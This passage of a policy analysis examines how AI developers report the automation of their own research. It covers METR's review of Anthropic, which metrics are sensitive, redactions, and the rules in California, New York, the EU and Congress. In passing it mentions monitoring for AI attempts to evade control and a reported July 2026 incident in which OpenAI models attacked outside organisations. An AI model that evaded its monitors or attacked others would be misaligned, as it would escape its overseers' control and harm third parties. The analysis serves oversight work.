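Companies can also miss a warning in their own data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Anthropic's public report in August estimated AI's effect on its research at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just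 under two and an acknowledgement that the true figure might be higher. When an estimate is that uncertain, publishing the range is safer than publishing only whether the company thinks it has crossed the threshold.

Frequent reporting would produce more false alarms because each report could show a worrying jump by chance. Suppose five developers each publish four reports a year, and each report has a 5 percent chance of showing such a jump when nothing important has changed. Readers would see about one false alarm a year. Suppose also that each year there is a 10 percent chance that progress really accelerates at one of the five, and that a report would catch it 80 percent of the time. With these invented numbers, only about 7 percent of alarms would be real.

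If readers waited for two worrying reports in a row, they would see a false alarm about once in twenty years, provided the errors in successive reports were independent. They would catch 64 percent of real accelerations instead of 80, and about 56 percent of alarms would be real. But waiting for the second report would delay the warning by three months, the entire head start that Company Z's internal scores could give.

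In practice the errors would be correlated. A company that changed how it counted agent hours would probably show the same false rise in every later report. A second measure with different weaknesses is therefore better confirmation than a repeat of the first. If agent hours jumped, for example, the company could test its newest internal model within days and publish the score without waiting for the next quarter. If the score fit the old trend, readers could treat the jump as a change in how the company worked until later models gave them reason to think otherwise.

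## Who should see the figures, and what secrecy costs

If a developer published an unreleased model's scores within days of testing it, along with figures on how much research its agents do, competitors and foreign governments would read them too. OpenAI and Anthropic both give confidentiality as a reason for withholding information. Confidentiality can refer to preventing several separate harms, and a measure that prevents one may not prevent another.

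### What rivals, spies and investors could learn

The most serious commercial worry is that figures would reveal research methods. Many experiments fail, so a competitor gains a lot from learning which approach worked, even without the details. Suppose a company had reported in early 2024 that reinforcement learning had grown from 5 to 30 percent of its training compute, and that its newest internal model was far better at mathematics. That report would have given competitors a strong hint about reasoning models months before OpenAI released o1-preview, and so sped up the progress it was meant to warn about.

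Published figures could also show rivals how far ahead a company is. A developer that learns it is three months behind may cut its safety testing to catch up. But OpenAI has argued that companies hurry when they don't know how far their rivals have got. Both effects are plausible, and publication should slow a race if companies overestimate their rivals' progress and speed it up if they underestimate it. Nobody has measured which is more common.

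A foreign intelligence service could use the reports to choose its targets. The specimen report for Company X disclosed that an unreleased model that was good at finding security flaws had been in use since 12 July. The service would learn from this what was worth stealing and where to find it. General figures, such as total agent hours, would add much less, since any capable service already knows which companies lead.

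Companies that sell shares, on an exchange or privately, also worry that investors might buy because of a figure on research automation and sue if it proved misleading. Fixed definitions and outside checks would reduce this risk, since it comes from inaccurate figures rather than revealing ones. Secrecy could increase it, because a lawsuit might bring out confidential figures that differ from the public ones.

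Reporting may also discourage companies from measuring at all. In a June 2025 note on what developers should share, METR acknowledged that disclosure could give companies a reason to avoid discovering risks, according to the news aggregator PulseAugur. A company that never estimates how much AI speeds up its research has no estimate to report. Keeping reports confidential would not solve this if officials might act on them, so a reporting rule would have to specify which measurements companies must make.

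### Which metrics reveal most

The proposed metrics differ greatly in how much they would give away. The grades below are rough judgements.

| What the company reports | What a competitor or attacker could learn | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher headcount and staff estimates of labour speedup | Very little | Low |
| Agent hours, AI's share of code, and tasks at each automation level | How far the company trusts agents with its research | Low |
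| Capital share and total computing power | The rough size of the research budget | Medium |
| Capability scores of unreleased models | The size of the company's lead, and when to expect a strong release | Medium |
| Computing power by activity | Which stage of training the company is betting on | Medium, or high if the categories are narrow |
| Compute efficiency | Whether the company has found much better methods | High |
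| Bottlenecks and forecasts for future models | What limits the company and what it expects to achieve | High |
| Permission lists, results of staged attacks and gaps in monitoring | How to get past the company's safeguards | High, mainly for security |

Developers' choices about what to publish fit this order fairly well. OpenAI and Anthropic have volunteered agent hours and other usage figures, and Anthropic has also published scores for unreleased models. But Bot Mutiny reports that METR could not publicly describe some key intermediate measures, its estimates of algorithmic progress, or the details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

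The least sensitive figures are mostly poor evidence of faster progress. Compute efficiency is much better evidence, but it is closely related to the estimates of algorithmic progress that Anthropic withheld. Scores for unreleased models are the best compromise because they show how fast the models are improving without revealing how the company improved them.

### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

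Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's November 2026 assessment. In return, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so, and whether any finding depended significantly on what was missing. METR opened the assessment with a statement about the redactions and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the information Anthropic wanted to protect.

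The redactions weakened some findings more than others. Outsiders can partly check METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, because they can see and refit the scores. They have much less evidence for judging whether AI caused most of the acceleration.

The redacted analysis of bottlenecks may be the biggest loss. METR found nothing that would obviously stop further acceleration over the next year, but sceptics can't check which bottlenecks it examined or how closely.

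METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", and it disclosed two reasons for caution about that judgement. First, METR could lose future access to companies if it criticises a company's redactions. Second, one member of the team had discussed a job at Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. These disclosures are useful, but without the missing evidence readers can't check whether either problem affected METR's conclusions.

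Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and responsible scaling officer, defended the redactions. According to Brinsa, he conceded that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Anthropic has called for the industry to slow down, and publishing ways to speed up research would work against that. Secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead, so outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered. METR passed on the company's explanation without endorsing it.

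Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if Anthropic would not otherwise have allowed the report. Accepting them on those terms is fair for a first voluntary assessment but would be a poor rule for regular reporting, because a company could remove more evidence as its research accelerated.

Redactions on this scale can be avoided. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk that AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' intentions. METR wrote that none of the four had removed anything important to its conclusions, apart from any exceptions noted in the report. Developers may find it easier to let outsiders publish evidence about their agents' behaviour than evidence about how they build better models.

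### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report shows a different drawback of secrecy. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had sped up its research a good deal compared with working without AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

The private version, which METR read, gave a figure just below two, but with less certainty. Brinsa reports that the company thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

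The public wording was consistent with both Anthropic's best estimate and a speedup of 1.2, so readers could not know that the company thought the speedup might already have passed two. This mattered because METR thought it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic could have written "about two, and possibly more" without revealing any of its methods, so fear of helping competitors doesn't justify this omission. Confidentiality is a good reason to withhold the calculation behind an estimate, but a much weaker reason to withhold its uncertainty.

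Anthropic checked for problems of this kind before publishing the report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft distorted or left out anything known inside Anthropic, or hid too much of it. The review took 24 minutes, and Claude began by pointing out that it was a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's own assessment.

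A model can search far more internal material than a human auditor could in the same time, and no secrets have to leave the company. But the model may miss the same problems its developer misses, and Anthropic decides what to do about the model's objections. An outside auditor could run the same check with its own questions and see the unedited answers.

### The public, governments and outside evaluators

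The Institute for Progress put publication by the companies first among its 23 proposals, so it evidently considers the confidentiality problem manageable. It also says that judging the risks requires more than "open letters and private studies from AI companies".

To deal with theft more directly, the think tank wants US defence and intelligence agencies, the government's testing office CAISI and federally funded research centres to agree on security guidelines for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also wants intelligence agencies to counter threats against US AI companies. These measures would address much of the worry about foreign spies, since a thief gains far more from the weights than from a figure on agent hours, but less of the worry that figures will reveal methods. Because the think tank wants publication to be voluntary, each company would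 still decide which figures were safe to publish.

Under OpenAI's blueprint, developers would also share measurements with CAISI. Officials there could see details that would be risky to publish, and could compare companies that would not show each other their records.

Anthropic has refused to share the redacted evidence with British legislators. On 27 November 2026, the chair of the House of Commons committee that covers business and science wrote to the company to ask for the full METR report. A week later Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026) that the missing material was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

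The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied by letter the same day. Byrne (2026) accepted that there was a case for withholding the material from the public, but not from a committee that would treat it as confidential. He asked for a copy on those terms by 11 December.

Byrne's argument is stronger, because other developers can't copy methods from a report they never see. If Anthropic objected that committees sometimes leak and that few MPs can interpret training data, that would be a reason to send the report to a specialist body, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, and let its experts brief the committee.

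White's letter also mentions a proposal by Dario Amodei for a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Nobody could enforce such a limit without knowing how fast a company's research was going. If Anthropic wants one, it will eventually have to show somebody in government the kind of evidence it is now withholding.

Voluntary access can also end whenever a company chooses. In September, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could obtain evidence that Anthropic would not volunteer, but it would cover only one point in time, and an early warning needs figures at regular intervals.

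A serious weakness of confidential reports to a government is that the public might never find out if officials received alarming figures and did nothing. A government that wanted its own companies to win the AI race could have reasons to keep quiet, and other countries would get no warning.

Outside evaluators can examine evidence too detailed for a quarterly form and interview the researchers who produced it, but they have to protect what they learn. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This lowers the risk of a leak but can't remove it. According to METR's *Updates*, attackers stole a key for accessing public AI models from the organisation in 2026 and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached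 no sensitive information.

Regular assessments would need more staff, but hiring them would be feasible. METR's work at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half people for eleven weeks, or about 27 person-weeks. Four such assessments a year at each of five developers would take roughly 550 person-weeks, or about a dozen full-time staff. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so the main obstacle might be access rather than money. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and it dropped the planned check on its computing power before METR had reached a conclusion.

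A reporting scheme could serve all three audiences. According to PulseAugur's summary, METR's 2025 note suggested sharing some information only with government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. The public could get automation levels and the scores of unreleased models, with honest uncertainty ranges. A government office could also get forecasts and a breakdown of computing power by activity. Evaluators could examine the raw records behind both sets of figures and say publicly whether the published ones gave a fair picture.

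### Sharing internal models with rivals

A more radical proposal, internal model transparency, would require a developer to give researchers at rival companies access to the model itself once its own staff could use it. Trusted outside investigators might also get access. Supporters want to weaken the race by making an internal model less of a private advantage.

Suppose Company A has the best coding model and Company B has the best scientific data. Today A can use its model to speed up its own research and overtake B in science. If B's researchers could use that model too, A would lose this advantage, while B would still have its data. A would then have less reason to spend heavily on a model for automating AI research, since its competitors would share the benefit, and every company might prefer to wait for another to build it.

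Developers value exclusive access. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its models after OpenAI staff used Claude Code shortly before the launch of GPT-5. A rule that rivals must be able to use the same model as a company's own staff might be easier to enforce than most rules on research, because an inspector would only have to confirm that rivals had access.

Confirming that could still be difficult. A company might offer rivals a weakened version, charge a prohibitive price, or limit a model to a small team and argue that it wasn't yet in general internal use. Rivals could also copy a model by training their own on its answers, which is known as distillation. The Institute for Progress wants the US government to help companies stop foreign rivals from distilling their models.

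The proposal could also speed up the industry at first, because lagging companies would get better research tools. The incentive to build strong coding models would shrink but not disappear, because developers would still want to sell them to customers. A rule that covered only American companies would leave Chinese developers free to keep their best models to themselves.

Internal model transparency would therefore be fairly certain to speed up the developers who are behind, but it might not slow the leaders. It also wouldn't replace reporting, because rivals would learn what a model could do, but neither they nor the public would learn how much of its developer's research the model was doing.

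### What aggregation, delay, ranges and marked redactions lose

A less drastic approach would be for an industry body to collect figures from every developer and publish only the average. But suppose five companies' models each gain 15 points a year on a capability index, and then one company doubles its pace to 30. The average gain rises only to 18 points, and readers might dismiss the change as noise. An average also protects secrets poorly when there are few companies. If only two take part, each can work out the other's figure from the average and its own.

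A company can instead combine its own categories, for example by reporting all training compute as one number. This hides which training method it favours, but it can also hide important changes. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra, the GPUs assigned to reinforcement learning on that class of model fell by 59 percent, while the total across all its models barely changed.

Delay works better for research methods, which lose their commercial value as competitors catch up. But if a report is delayed for longer than the gap between a model's internal use and its release, it gives the public no early warning about that model. That gap was six weeks for Claude Mythos Preview, so even a two-month delay would have been too long. At 30 points a year, models gain 15 points during a six-month delay, as much as Anthropic's models used to gain in a year. Officials should therefore see the figures at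 once, even if the public has to wait for some of them.

A company can report a range to hide a figure it knows or to show that it is unsure. Hiding a known figure this way can obscure large changes and exaggerate small ones. If a company reported the share of its computing that goes to internal inference in bands of ten percentage points, readers would not see a rise from 11 to 19 percent, but a rise from 19 to 21 percent would appear as a move to a higher band. A range that shows uncertainty, however, makes a report more accurate. Readers of METR's assessment learned more from its range of 1.3 to 3 than they would have from "about two" alone.

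Marked redactions at least show readers that something is missing, and METR's table also gave them an idea of what it was. But readers still don't know whether the missing evidence would make them more or less worried. A neutral referee could reduce this problem by deciding, in place of the company, which redactions are justified.

A company can also avoid marking redactions by leaving evidence out from the start. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers Anthropic's February Risk Report, had no specific redactions to comment on. But the Risk Report relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to exclude that evidence. A fixed list of items for every report would make such omissions visible, because the company would have to fill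 in each item or mark it as withheld.

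## What current laws and pending bills require about internal use

California requires large developers to tell the state about risks from internal use, and New York will do the same from 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act also covers at least some internal use. None of these laws clearly requires a company to report how much of its research is done by AI. An EU code of practice and a White House accord add voluntary commitments. Several bills in Congress and a proposed framework from an advocacy group would go further.

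### California's confidential summaries

California's *SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, places its main duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks, including those from using its models internally.

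Every three months, the company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. It can set another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. The law doesn't specify what a summary must contain or require the company to attach the assessment or any test results.

The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. It does not include faster AI research, although that could make all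 of these dangers arrive sooner.

Only officials with a specific need to know may read the summaries, and the public can't obtain them under the state's public records law. The statute lets officials forward incident and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, treat this power as covering the summaries too, but the clause doesn't mention them. The emergency services office's annual report, due from January 2027, covers only incidents. The office might therefore never pass on an alarming summary.

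Amendments to the bill removed internal-use risk assessments from the public disclosure requirements and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for a California Assembly committee. They also narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. For example, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. This helps explain why the Institute for Progress reads state law as not requiring OpenAI to report the July 2026 incident in which its models attacked outside organisations.

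Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for a frontier developer. At OpenAI, one in ten researchers uses more than $1 million worth of computing a year, at the prices the company charges its customers.

California defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that some capable models may not reach. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said in December that most Claude models released in 2026 had used less than that. If he counted training as the statute does, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, those models fall outside the definition, and Anthropic's summaries don't have to cover them. Better algorithms could make this more common. If the computing needed for a given score falls by 60 percent in a year, a company can match last year's 10^26-operation model with 4 × 10^25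 operations. The efficiency gains that an early warning should detect could therefore also put capable models outside the law's definition. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update it.

### New York's stronger version

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act uses the same revenue and computing thresholds and definition of catastrophic risk as California's law, but differs in several ways that affect early warning.

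| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the summaries | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Schedule | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the company sets | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the office accepts |
| Who else in government may see them | The law names nobody | Any government body the office chooses |
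| Public access | None | None |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Power to add reporting duties | None for these summaries | The office may consider more reporting or publication |

The reporting schedule matters because models can go from internal use to public announcement in weeks, as Claude Mythos Preview did. If that model exceeded the threshold, a summary sent at the end of March would have reached officials a week before the announcement on 7 April. With reports every six months, officials would not have received a summary before the announcement. A company in California could adopt a six-month schedule by calling it reasonable, but in New York the office could reject it.

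New York will also require each large developer to file a disclosure statement listing its owners and contact details, and renew it at least every two years. The office will therefore know which companies to question but, as Kwon and Casper point out, not which internal models those companies have.

New York's most promising provision lets officials consider extra reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. They could try to use it to add automation levels and the scores of unreleased models to the quarterly summaries without a new law. A developer might object that the act concerns catastrophic risk, not the developer's research methods. The wording is broad enough to give officials a good case, but no court has tested it.

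California's emergency services office lacks this power, but it could add a voluntary question to the form that companies use. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. If several companies answered the question in the same format, legislators elsewhere would have a tested model to copy.

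### A company that complies while its automation stays unknown

A risk assessment estimates whether a model could cause a particular harm, given the company's safeguards. A report on AI research automation states how much of the research AI does. Either can change without the other. A new model might be much better at biology, which raises the risk of misuse, while researchers use it no more than the old one. Or researchers might hand most of their experiments to a model whose risks the company still considers low.

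In this invented example, Company Y has $2 billion in annual revenue and trained an internal model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It uses the model for research throughout the year and doesn't release it. Its framework commits it to testing the model every quarter for each danger in the California statute.

| Quarter | Research that AI leads (AL4 or above) | Summary sent to the state |
|---|---|---|
| January–March | 5% | Low risk. The model fails the weapons tests, and monitors catch staged attempts to evade control. |
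| April–June | 15% | Low risk, for the same reasons. |
| July–September | 35% | Low risk. The company has added a second monitor. |
| October–December | 60% | Low risk, for the same reasons. |

Company Y has met every duty. It has published its framework, followed it and reviewed it within the year. It has sent four accurate summaries and had no incidents to report. It did not have to publish a transparency report because it gave no one outside the company access to the model. The share of its research led by AI rose from 5% to more than half, but the state received nothing that would show this.

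The company could have mentioned automation voluntarily. It might have decided that heavy reliance on AI made loss of control more likely and said so in its assessment. But readers may learn little even from an assessment that directly addresses acceleration, as Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" showed. Company Y could truthfully have used the same phrase in all four summaries.

Whistleblower protection would not fill the gap either. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to address the risk of critical safety incidents, if they reasonably believe they are reporting a violation or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An employee who noticed only that research was speeding up might have no such violation or danger to report.

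SB 53 offers one indirect way to get the missing figure. A large developer can face a penalty for breaking its own framework, so if it promised there to publish its automation levels every quarter, that promise would be enforceable. The company could still withdraw the promise by amending the framework, but it would have to publish a justification within 30 days, which would alert the public to the change. Without such a promise, a company could stop publishing the figure without telling anyone.

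In its findings, the California Legislature wrote that the state needed a law to "track the frontier of artificial intelligence research" so that officials and the public would learn of grave dangers. The duties it created are narrower than that aim. Adding one line to the quarterly summary, giving the share of research at each automation level, would directly serve the broader aim.

### What the EU's rules cover

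The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. Companies can voluntarily sign the accompanying Code of Practice and use it to show that they comply. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes such risk when training uses more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold.

Whether the Act covers a model that never leaves the company is a matter of interpretation. Kwon and Casper set out the argument that it does:

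1. The Act applies to AI systems that a company puts into service, and its definition of this includes supplying a system for the company's own use.
2. Its rules for general-purpose models refer to placing a model on the market, which seems to exclude internal use.
3. However, an explanatory passage in the Act (Recital 97) treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service.
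4. Developers usually connect internal models to tools and company data, which turns them into such systems.

The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper argue that speeding up the development of a commercial model doesn't qualify. Their reading is reasonable, though the boundaries are untested and the step from models to systems relies on a recital, which guides interpretation but creates no duties of its own.

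How much regulators receive depends on whether internal use counts as placing a model on the market. Under the Code, a company writes a Safety and Security Framework, which describes its procedures in general terms. For each model it places on the market, it also writes a Model Report with detailed test results and descriptions of capabilities. Kwon and Casper conclude that for purely internal models, regulators would mainly see the framework. This conclusion is in tension with their argument from Recital 97, because if internal use does count as placing a model on the market, the Model Report should be due as well.

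The Code requires a company to update its Model Report when the model's capabilities change materially, rather than every quarter. Such a change could come from giving the model new tools or more computing power to run on. These updates could reveal changes sooner than reports on a fixed schedule. But the company decides whether a change is material, and it might judge each of twenty small improvements immaterial even if together they are material.

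The reports go to the European Commission's AI Office, not to the public. Regulators can request further documents, which gives them more power than California's emergency services office has, provided they know what to ask for. The Code also requires companies to report serious incidents throughout a model's life, even if they never release the model. Fines can be much larger than in the United States. The Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the Commission fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

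A complete Model Report would describe what a model can do and why the company considers it safe, but it would not necessarily include the share of the company's research that AI leads. Company Y might therefore comply in Europe too without disclosing that figure.

### The gaps, and a guide for filling in the reports

Kwon and Casper compared the two state laws, the EU rules and one federal bill as they stood in January 2026, and found that they share three weaknesses. The rules don't make clear which internal uses they cover. They rely on assessments made at particular moments, although internal systems change continuously. Regulators also can't find out independently which internal systems exist or how companies use them.

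Both state laws require a company's framework to explain how it reviews risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines "extensively". The word could refer to the number of users, the length of use or how much the company depends on the results. A company might treat a model as experimental for months while its researchers rely on it every day.

Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes and connects to new tools daily throughout February. By March the system may be much more capable than when it was assessed, but if the company considers each change minor, no new disclosure is due before the next quarterly summary. Continuous records of changes would deal with this better than more frequent summaries, though regulators would need technical staff to interpret them.

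Regulators have little information about internal use besides the company's own account, and this is the hardest weakness to fix. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where US inspectors work on site, and with medicine, where drug companies submit trial protocols before testing. These are useful precedents for confidential access, but nuclear inspectors check a plant against established standards, and there is not yet an agreed way to measure AI research automation.

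Kwon and Casper set out the trade-offs between ways of defining which systems a law covers, but don't recommend one. A law could apply to any system that does important work for its developer, which targets the right systems but relies on the developer to identify them. Or it could apply once a model has used a certain amount of computing for inference, which is easier to verify but may include harmless uses and miss dangerous ones. The inference threshold would also help with early warning, because companies would have to measure how much computing power their internal models use, and a sharp rise in that figure is one of the better signs that agents are taking over research.

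Maheshwari and colleagues aim to improve the internal-use risk reports that companies submit under existing laws. Their guide proposes a common standard that would suit California, New York and the EU. They want a new report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The report would explain why this use is safe. To limit the work, it would usually cover only the most capable or riskiest internal model. Companies would send evidence about insider threats mainly to regulators and leave it out of public summaries.

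They also read the EU rules more broadly than Kwon and Casper do. In their view, all three sets of rules require companies to report on their safeguards for internal use and the risks that remain. A company unsure whose interpretation is right could follow the guide and comply under either reading.

Summaries that followed the guide would be more useful than the statutes require, because a regulator could compare each company's argument with the evidence for it. But the guide is voluntary and designed for judging risk. It calls for a report when a model is new or riskier, so a company whose staff tripled their use of an existing model might see no reason to write another one. Maheshwari and colleagues cite the pace of research automation as a reason for regular, detailed reporting. A regulator who wanted to track that pace would need to add a measure of it to the reports.

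### The Americans for Responsible Innovation framework and the bills in Congress

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, has made the proposal closest to a requirement for automation figures. Its framework would require developers to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, and would give the federal government a closer view of AI's role in that work (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 26 October 2026). The framework is not a bill, so it would need a sponsor in Congress before it could become law.

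A duty to disclose how a company uses AI would clearly improve on the state laws, because it would apply even when the company considered its models safe. But if the duty were loosely worded, a company could truthfully write that its agents "assist with coding, experiments and analysis" in every report from 2025 to 2030. To make an acceleration visible, a law would have to require specific figures, such as the share of tasks at each automation level, and keep their definitions fixed.

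Americans for Responsible Innovation had already criticised California's approach in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), which argued that the transparency SB 53 provides is not enough on its own. The criticism also applies to publishing automation figures, which would not oblige anyone to act.

Members of Congress have focused on testing and approving models. The original FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte and other representatives introduced in July 2026, would have required model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments, with heavier duties for larger developers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that the bill was also meant to prevent a patchwork of state rules.

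Lori Trahan, one of the original sponsors, has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares her version with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so the California and New York summaries would continue.

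| Proposal | Who would check models | What it could reveal about internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Depends on what they examine; the bill sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Little about a model that its developer never releases, if checks begin with an application for approval |
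| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Test results for models before staff start using them |

The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. That would be a strong control on products, but Company Y never applies to release its model, so the government would learn nothing about it from the approval process alone. The regulator would need a separate power to examine internal models.

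Of the three, the SAFE AI Act would do the most for early warning. Its evaluators would test models before internal deployment as well as before release, and would work where they could see how staff used the models. Hashim and colleagues call it the first bill to deal directly with recursive self-improvement, partly because it could lead to limits on automated research. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, and at the pace METR found at Anthropic, models would improve as much in that time as they used to in three years.

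An earlier Senate bill studied by Kwon and Casper, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025, would require developers to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request. This power could be ineffective for models used only inside the company. The main sanction is a ban on deploying a model without complying, and the bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company. The ban would therefore have little effect on a developer that kept its model internal, and the department might not know there was anything to request.

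The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed by then. When they do, they could add a reporting duty that doesn't depend on a model's release.

### The White House accord's deadlines

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. (The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI.) The accord's first deadline falls before New York's law takes effect. On 3 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

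These deadlines are for appointing people and writing standards, not for publishing figures on AI research automation, but the standards could make such figures more likely. An auditor with access to work records and computing logs could check an automation index much as a financial auditor checks revenue, and could confirm that a company had not changed its definitions between reports. If the January standards leave out research automation, each company will decide whether its auditor examines it.

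## Whether a reported figure could lead a government to act

Neither California's law nor New York's sets any consequence if an auditor confirms that a company's models are improving twice as fast as before. The closest thing to a real test of whether such a finding leads to action is at Anthropic, whose policy names a level of acceleration that should change how the company works. In November 2026, Anthropic told investors it had reached that level.

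### Anthropic's warning level for automated research

The threshold is in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the company can meet it in two ways. One is to build a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to double the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two years would at the baseline rate. The doubling has three conditions:

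- The comparison is with both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant AI help and the fastest pace it has sustained without such help.
- Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- If the trend continued, it would have to seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects such a doubling, so it does not have to wait for benchmark trends, which lag behind the research.

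Whether a reported figure could lead a government to act can depend on the baseline. Anthropic's models improve almost twice as fast as they used to, but METR's estimate of AI's contribution implies that they improve only about 1.6 times as fast as they would without AI, which is well short of a doubling.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that it had not yet met the threshold, but added that "we are less confident in this assessment" than before, according to the technology news site SiliconANGLE. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic did not plan to release its strongest internal model, which it called Model 2, but was not slowing development broadly.

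METR reviewed the report and agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. These findings are compatible because a company should reach a warning level before its models become dangerous. Zinner writes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July. After reading METR's separate assessment of Anthropic in October, Cotra concluded that the company had crossed it.

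Anthropic's position then changed within weeks, mostly in the documents for its planned stock market listing.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Risk report | Not met, with less confidence than before |
| 26 October | Prospectus | It might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | It had failed to identify one in time in the past, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
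| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model does not meet it, though the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment | Met, based on expected future models and the overall rate of progress |

The last two entries are consistent, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's research as a whole. But an official who read only the system card would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the company.

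### A threshold that the company judges for itself

Anthropic deserves some credit for this decision, which shows that a company judging its own threshold will not always judge in its own favour. It relied on its expectations, as its policy allows, when it could have waited for clearer evidence from its current models.

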